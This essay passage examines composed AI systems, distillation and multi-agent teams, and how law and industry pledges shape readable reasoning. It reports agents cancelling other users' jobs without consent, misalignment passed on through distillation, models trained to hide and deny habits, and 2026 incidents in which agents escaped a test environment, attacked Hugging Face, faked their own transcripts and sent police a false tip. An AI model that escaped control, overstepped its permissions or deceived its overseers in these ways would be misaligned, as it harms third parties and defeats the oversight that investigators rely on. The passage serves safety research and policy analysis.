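Wentworth argued that selection would happen even if nobody asked for a search. Someone far down the tree might ignore their task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is compelling, true or not, the people above will pass it on. If one workspace in 10,000 produced such a message, the twenty-round tree from earlier would contain about 210 of them, and the more compelling ones would be more likely to reach the top.

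Dai doubted that experience with human institutions supported this, because people in institutions have different interests and copies of one person mostly don't. Wentworth replied that he had seen many coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was trying to game the system. Another participant thought frequent experiments might keep persuasive falsehoods from spreading. Nobody seems to have tested any of this in a large tree, so any estimate of the danger is a guess.

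Distilling the tree wouldn't remove the danger. The network would learn to produce the winning summary, leaving no record of the other 99,999 drafts. With external reasoning, the trace at least preserves the sub-question, and a reviewer could reasonably object if it requests the most convincing summary instead of the most accurate one.

### What teams of agents did in 2026

Shen, Zhu and colleagues report in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that individually aligned agents can act in misaligned ways as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigate the cause.

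In the main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job into eight modules and gave each to a coder agent with its own context. The coders couldn't message one another. Their program had to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered at most 14 treatments. But 28 patients had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

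With some models, teams chose much less safely than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for the two least capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

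Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients and, if they did, less likely to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap across all the models from 24 points to four. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

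Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. It worked better to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. The specification alone helped modestly, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test more. Together, the lead and the specification brought teams on the sepsis task back into the range of single agents. They mostly did the same on the news task, but an eight-point gap remained for Opus 4.6.

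Like Ought's tree, these teams divided the job, kept contexts separate and passed no messages between workers, but the coders could also run commands and edit shared files. Nothing in the results suggests that the team developed a hidden aim. It did worse because no part had the job of looking at the whole. The iron recipe can miss that five papers are about the same patients for a similar reason. The remedy is a lead who can inspect and change everything, which is awkward for anyone who separates components for safety because that lead is the most agent-like part of the system.

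In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, users shared something that couldn't satisfy them all. Either one coordinator agent received everyone's requests, or each user had a separate agent that could communicate with the others.

| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
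|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic figures show the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In a fourth setting, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

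The agents failed in several ways. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so training on the group's score could well encourage it. The personal assistants often placed an order before a relevant message had reached their context.

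Agents sometimes did better with less communication. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that shared only the calendar and written patient notes succeeded 81.0% of the time, versus 69.5% for those that could also send messages. Instructions had a larger effect. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's score without those instructions. With the computing budget, adding a lead that ranked jobs by value raised the scores of teams of four and eight above the coordinator's, but didn't do so for teams of sixteen.

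A question-answering tree usually works for one person, and its components don't have competing jobs that could cancel each other out. This study is therefore less relevant to Ought's tree than to what may happen when many people's composed systems interact. In both studies, a single agent with all the information often did better than a team, so neither supports the idea that separation alone makes a system safer.

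### Distillation can copy a bad trait or leave it behind

Distillation can also pass on a teacher's traits through data that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes experiments in which Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree and had it output only numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

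Subliminal learning mainly happened when the teacher and student were the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can also happen between different models, but much more weakly. Using small Pythia models, they counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and were trained on data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of under one point.

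Developers who distil a tree may well start from the same model that runs its components, which is the riskiest choice by this measure. Reading the traces and deleting the bad ones might not be enough.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* nevertheless proposes distillation as a way to remove misalignment. Suppose a model became capable through training in which it often cheated, and its developers fear that it also learned worse behavior. They couldn't have removed the cheating from that training without losing capability, but they can choose what kind of examples the finished model produces. They pick tasks on which it behaves well, filter out any remaining cheating, and use the other examples to train a weaker model that they trust.

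This could fail if the examples contain sabotage that is too subtle to detect, or if they carry the teacher's goals subliminally. Whatever the examples contain, training a capable model might also tend to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well only to pursue other goals later. A more speculative hope is that the student would only imitate a schemer, and would be easier to correct because it behaved less consistently. If so, distillation could make a system less of an agent, the opposite of what the original argument assumes.

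Prasanna and colleagues, who also work at Redwood Research, tested filtered distillation with a harmless stand-in for misalignment. They prompted the teacher to prefer owls, wolves or elephants, then had it answer chat questions and maths olympiad problems. They removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference, but the student still expressed it 34% of the time. They then trained a student on 1,000 examples sixteen times each, instead of 16,000 examples once. It improved just as much at maths, but expressed the preference only 2% of the time.

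The researchers don't know exactly why repetition helps, and a fondness for owls is much simpler than a hidden plan. Having the trusted model rewrite the teacher's answers also reduced the preference, to 5%, but maths accuracy was 53% instead of 77%. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives related evidence about capabilities. A few steps of further training can usually restore a capability that a model has supposedly unlearned, but a new student trained from scratch to imitate that model doesn't acquire the capability.

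Distillation can also help expose a hidden trait. Prasanna and colleagues took 14 models that other researchers had trained to have a secret habit and deny it, and distilled each back into its base model. When asked directly, the 14 models admitted the habit 22% of the time on average. Their students admitted it 65% of the time, measured at the point in training when each student admitted it most often. A smaller student from a different base admitted it only 18% of the time, and students of models that had learned concealment by another method only 7%. Developers could use such a student to audit a component, then discard the student and keep running the composed system.

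### Memory, goals, permissions and questions

How much a system acts as an agent depends less on the number of networks in it than on what its designers let it remember and do. A distilled network that answers one question and stops is less of an agent than a composed system that keeps notes, runs for months and can spend money.

Ought's workspaces keep nothing from one question to the next, so a component has no way to resume a plan. Some kinds of memory, such as a store of verdicts on iron papers, change this very little. The store can spread a mistake, but it contains no instructions for later calls. But if an orchestrator leaves instructions in a file for its own future runs, it could resume a plan, so operators should be able to read and erase that file.

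Some goals can be completed, such as deciding whether a paper reports a randomised trial. Once a component has decided, it has nothing left to pursue. But an instruction to keep someone's iron level normal has no end point, and it gives the system a reason to work around obstacles, which could include a person who wants to switch it off. Budgets and deadlines help by limiting the task, as in Drexler's task-bound services.

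A system that only returns text can do harm only through the people or programs that use it. If the system has tools, its bad decisions take effect immediately. In Paliskara and colleagues' study, the agents could cancel other people's jobs because the software allowed it. In a more serious case, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing. Permissions can also be conditional. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until an assistant had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

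The choice of sub-questions probably matters most in a system that has no tools. Unlike a fixed program, an orchestrator writes them in response to what it has found so far, so a model with its own goal would have the most influence in that role. Developers could make the orchestrator submit all its sub-questions before any are answered, and have a person or a trusted model check them. But the system then couldn't follow up on unexpected answers.

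## Why do developers move toward a single network, and what could offset that?

Restrictions like these usually make a system perform somewhat worse, so its developers will be tempted to relax them. Ought argued in 2022 that developers face this temptation whenever they can score a system's final results, because they can almost always raise the score by tuning every part to it. As they do, the parts gradually lose their separate meaning. Ought called this kind of training an attractor because developers who have built a system around it find it hard to go back.

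### How a score takes over

Suppose the iron recipe has n components with adjustable settings θ₁, …, θₙ, and S is the average rating that users give its advice. Developers first choose settings θ₁*, …, θₙ* that make each component good at its own job. If they then adjust all the settings together, the best rating available to them is

max S(θ₁, …, θₙ) ≥ S(θ₁*, …, θₙ*),

because they can always keep the original settings. The two sides are equal only if doing every separate job well also happens to produce the highest possible rating.

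With iron, that is unlikely. Users may prefer clear advice, and a summary is clearer when fewer trials disagree. End-to-end training could therefore teach the bias check to report a high risk of bias for any trial that contradicts the majority. The trace would still have a field called "risk of bias", but the value would partly measure how much the trial complicated the summary. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the system's rating would rise even as the bias check became less accurate.

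The inequality covers only the score that the developers chose, and only questions like the ones in training. So Ought claimed an advantage for end-to-end training on "any one metric", not on everything people care about. It also pointed out that researchers in computer vision and language processing had replaced structured systems with end-to-end ones that did much better. Ought thought habit mattered too. It believed that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that they leaned towards training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

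### Who would keep the rule?

Ought hoped that process-based systems could also preserve their design. In its proposal, one component suggests changes and explains why. For example, it might suggest retraining the bias check on user ratings in order to raise those ratings. A second component weighs the costs and benefits, and would reject this change because each component must have a role that makes sense without reference to the overall score. Ought conceded that this is the weaker attractor. This safeguard protects only systems that already have the rule, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and components without one.

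A commenter on Ought's post agreed that such a rule would work, but asked why the system's maintainers would add it when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the final score. This objection seems right, because the rule is software and lasts only as long as its maintainers want it.

One reply is that developers have their own reason to want insight into how a system gets its results. If they tune it only to those results, it may misbehave in situations that the training data didn't cover, which would worry maintainers even if they ignored the risk to everyone else. This incentive is probably strongest for failures that customers notice. If the iron system gave dangerous advice about children because its training questions were all about adults, its owner would hear about it. But if its summaries slowly became more flattering, the owner might only see better ratings.

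The first commenter thought modular systems could win for a different reason: developers can reuse the modules. To build a robot arm, developers could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or they could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared way of describing objects. The general networks cost more to train, but developers can spread that cost across many products.

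Suppose, using invented figures, that an end-to-end network costs $2 million per product, while a modular design's two general networks cost $10 million together, plus $100,000 to adapt them to each product. The modular design is cheaper from the sixth product onwards. With 20 products it costs $12 million instead of $40 million, a saving of $1.4 million per product. The commenter added that this advantage holds only while training costs more than use. If the modular design costs one cent more per task, the saving is gone after 140 million tasks per product.

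### Would a safe design keep up?

Christiano wanted each powerful AI technique to have an aligned version (one that tries to do what people want) that works nearly as well. Otherwise, developers who used the unsafe version would have an advantage over those who didn't.

Distillation was supposed to let amplification meet this standard, because a distilled network can be as cheap to run as an unaligned network of the same kind. Developers who keep the tree give up that low running cost. They can still compete where the extra cost is small or customers will pay for the record, but that is a much narrower claim than Christiano's.

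Wei Dai doubted that amplification could meet the standard even with distillation. He argued that it could be aligned if people broke tasks into small enough pieces, or match the best systems if they used larger ones, but not both. People can't turn many of their mental shortcuts into sub-questions because they can't describe them, but reinforcement learning can find shortcuts without anyone describing them. Dai also pointed out that a competitor could copy Christiano's own method and use larger pieces.

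Christiano answered that he was only trying to match particular techniques, not everything a rival might do. He also thought that amplification, by alternating between search and imitation as AlphaZero did, could learn whatever reinforcement learning could. He saw doing this without introducing harmful optimisation as the difficult part.

Dai's counterexample involves searching for a string of 0s and 1s that passes a test, where the test depends on some number t. For strings of 20 digits, trying everything takes about a million attempts (2²⁰). Suppose a distilled network learns that the first digit of a solution almost always shows whether t is odd or even. If the tree needs a string of 21 digits, it assigns strings starting with 0 to one copy of the network and strings starting with 1 to another. Each copy still has 20 digits to search. The shortcut would help with the full problem, but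 the tree can't use it because each copy's question already fixes the first digit.

Another participant suggested that the tree first estimate how likely each half is to contain a solution. A network that had learned the shortcut could make this estimate, so the tree would usually search the half containing a solution first. This would make the search faster on average, though not in the worst case. Dai replied that this works only if people already know what form the shortcut takes, and that it could be more general, such as running a certain program on t and trying its guesses in order. The other participant hoped that a small set of all-purpose questions would capture enough of what networks learn.

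Distillation can make knowledge inaccessible to the rest of the tree as well as to people. End-to-end training largely avoids the problem because the parts don't have to communicate in words.

In a related discussion, someone estimated how much longer OpenAI would need to build human-level AI through amplification with safe distillation than without that restriction. They gave a 10% chance that it would take at most five times as long and a 60% chance of at most 100 times as long, and concluded that amplification would need help from governance. Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017 he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art agents of one common type safely. These are guesses, but even Christiano's leaves a substantial chance that the safe design would be slower.

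### What has happened since 2022

Neither of Ought's attractors has fully prevailed. Orchestrators and separate calls have spread, partly for the reason the commenter gave. Most developers rent a general model whose training cost is shared among a huge number of users. But the module they reuse turned out to be a whole language model, not a vision or planning network. Its developers train it end to end, and the modules exchange text.

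Developers have begun to train across that boundary on final results. When Shi and colleagues trained LAMaS's orchestrator on accuracy, time and cost, the training changed which components ran and in what order. This shortens the record but doesn't necessarily change what any single message means.

In IMAGINE, the travel planner, reinforcement learning produced much better plans after the planner had taken over the judges' job of reviewing them. This is close to what Ought predicted, because the score improved while the planner's role became less clearly defined. But this happened inside one network, so it doesn't show how far separate models would drift from their roles if developers trained them together.

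The drift probably depends on which parts the developers train. If they train only the orchestrator and leave the workers fixed, the orchestrator has to write instructions the workers can already follow, mostly in ordinary language. If they train both on the final score, nothing prevents the orchestrator and workers from developing a private code.

Capital One, by contrast, kept the agents' roles separate when it distilled the model for its car-buying chatbot. The company wanted to be able to change one agent's instructions later without retraining, and separate roles probably make that easier.

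### Repairs and investigations

Being able to replace one part and keep the rest may be the best commercial argument for keeping parts separate. When Reppert and colleagues found that their system was reading the wrong paragraphs, they could replace the step that chose paragraphs without changing anything else. In a jointly trained system, the other parts may have adapted to the fault. Suppose the bias check is too strict, and the component that writes the summary has learned to treat "high risk" as "medium risk". If developers fix the bias check, the summary becomes too lenient. Switching one component to a newer model can cause the same problem, so joint training is least attractive for systems whose parts change often.

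High-stakes work also creates a need for records. According to a summary by ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events over their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs, and organisations that use the systems must keep them for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. Even when they apply, a single network that stores its inputs and outputs might well satisfy them, because a log of events doesn't necessarily include reasoning.

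Investigators can also rely on a record of what agents did only if separate software writes it and the agents can't edit it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, about 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them took part in the attack, and some successfully faked their own transcripts. Unlike a team of agents that report on their own work, Ought's recipes more or less meet both conditions by default, because ordinary code passes every answer along and can save a copy.

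### When the trace becomes evidence

Legal liability could push companies toward a single network or away from one. If a trace shows that the iron system skipped its bias check, the developer can fix the fault, but an injured user's lawyer can use the same trace in court.

The US health insurer UnitedHealth spent years fighting to limit what it had to disclose about nH Predict, a system involved in its decisions about care after a hospital stay. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* reports that in March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over internal documents, including policies, training materials and details of how its AI review board works. Companies that expect similar lawsuits have a reason to record as little as they can.

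Negligence law can protect developers who choose opaque designs, because an injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is harder when nobody can explain how the system reached its decision. Courts could instead require less proof from the injured person when the developer chose an opaque design, and developers could then use a good reasoning trace as a defence. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that liability could restrain AI agents, but only after three changes to the law. For now, liability gives developers only a weak reason to keep reasoning readable.

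Reporting laws add little incentive to keep reasoning external. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws make developers report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep. According to LawAI, California only requires developers to describe the incident briefly and state when it happened, why they are reporting it and whether they were using the model internally. LawAI recommends that California require developers to preserve evidence for five years and give the state power to demand records. Developers would then have to keep whatever evidence they had, but wouldn't have to build systems that produce readable evidence.

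### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) directly addresses readable reasoning. It applies only to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

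| Subject | What signatories agree to do | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Tell the EU's AI Office about material changes in risk, for example if a model's chain of thought is less legible | There is no test of legibility and no minimum |
| Outside evaluators | Give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and its chains of thought | Chains of thought are included only "if available", and models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt |
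| Safety measures | Use appropriate ones, such as making the chain of thought more transparent | This is only an example, and signatories can choose other measures |
| Documentation | Describe the model's architecture and how software components feed into one another, and keep this for at least ten years | The AI Office sees it on request, and it covers only what the signatory knows |
| Serious incidents | Analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident | The analysis needn't include readable reasoning |

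A company must submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith, but an interim report must already cover material changes in risk, so the company can't use the extension to delay reporting a material loss of legibility. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

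Constantin, writing during the debate over GPT-6 Astra, slightly overstated the code's effect by describing it as turning the 2025 position paper's request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the AI Office. The code lists a less legible chain of thought as one example of information that may matter, and a company could argue that a particular decline in legibility wasn't material. The same list includes new architectures that greatly improve capability or efficiency, so a company might have to report the architecture that caused the decline even if it disputed that the decline was material.

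The code does not require a company to keep a system's reasoning external. A signatory could distil a composed system into one network, report the change and still comply, as long as it could justify the remaining risk. The documentation duty comes closest to addressing composed systems, but it requires only a description of how the components fit together, not the messages they exchange on each run.

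The code isn't binding either, as LawAI explains, although the Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it. It is also uncertain how far the AI Act covers models used only internally. This is a serious gap, because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A company could keep its least readable models for its own use and might not have to report on them.

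### What developers have promised

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers create and publish evaluations of monitorability. Once standard evaluations exist, it wants developers to run them and report the results in model cards, the documents that describe a model to the public. These recommendations are voluntary, as were those in the earlier position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

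OpenAI and Google have published unflattering measurements of their own models' reasoning, which is better evidence of good intentions than a recommendation is. But publishing a measurement doesn't commit a company to stop if the number gets worse. Constantin notes that OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against a race into unmonitorability. If it is a race, a company that holds back alone loses ground to the others, so each could sincerely prefer readable models and still build less readable ones. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage, which is roughly why critics of amplification thought amplification would need governance.

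### Should capability wait for scrutability?

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that gains in capability must not reduce scrutability, meaning how well people can examine a system. They start from the incidents of 2026, which include the attack on Hugging Face as well as Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

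The argument is strong for incidents like these. The police receive the same false tip whether the agent misread its instructions, believed it was still in a simulation or knowingly deceived them. Investigators can't determine which explanation is true from the tip alone, yet each requires a different remedy and may make different people responsible.

As a strict rule, though, it would forbid too much. OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, so almost any improved base model could break the rule. It would be more practical to require developers to show that other safeguards make up for the lost readability before they use a less readable model where it could do serious harm. They could skip this where people can check the result itself, as with a computer-checked proof, which is correct even if no one can follow how the model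 found it.

Readable reasoning doesn't create accountability on its own. An insurer could keep a perfect trace of why it refused to pay for a patient's care, but that wouldn't help the patient unless they had a right to see the trace and challenge the decision.

A fairly modest rule for composed systems could require operators in high-stakes work to store the messages between components in a form investigators can read. Developers who use OpenAI's multi-agent mode couldn't currently comply, because OpenAI encrypts those messages.
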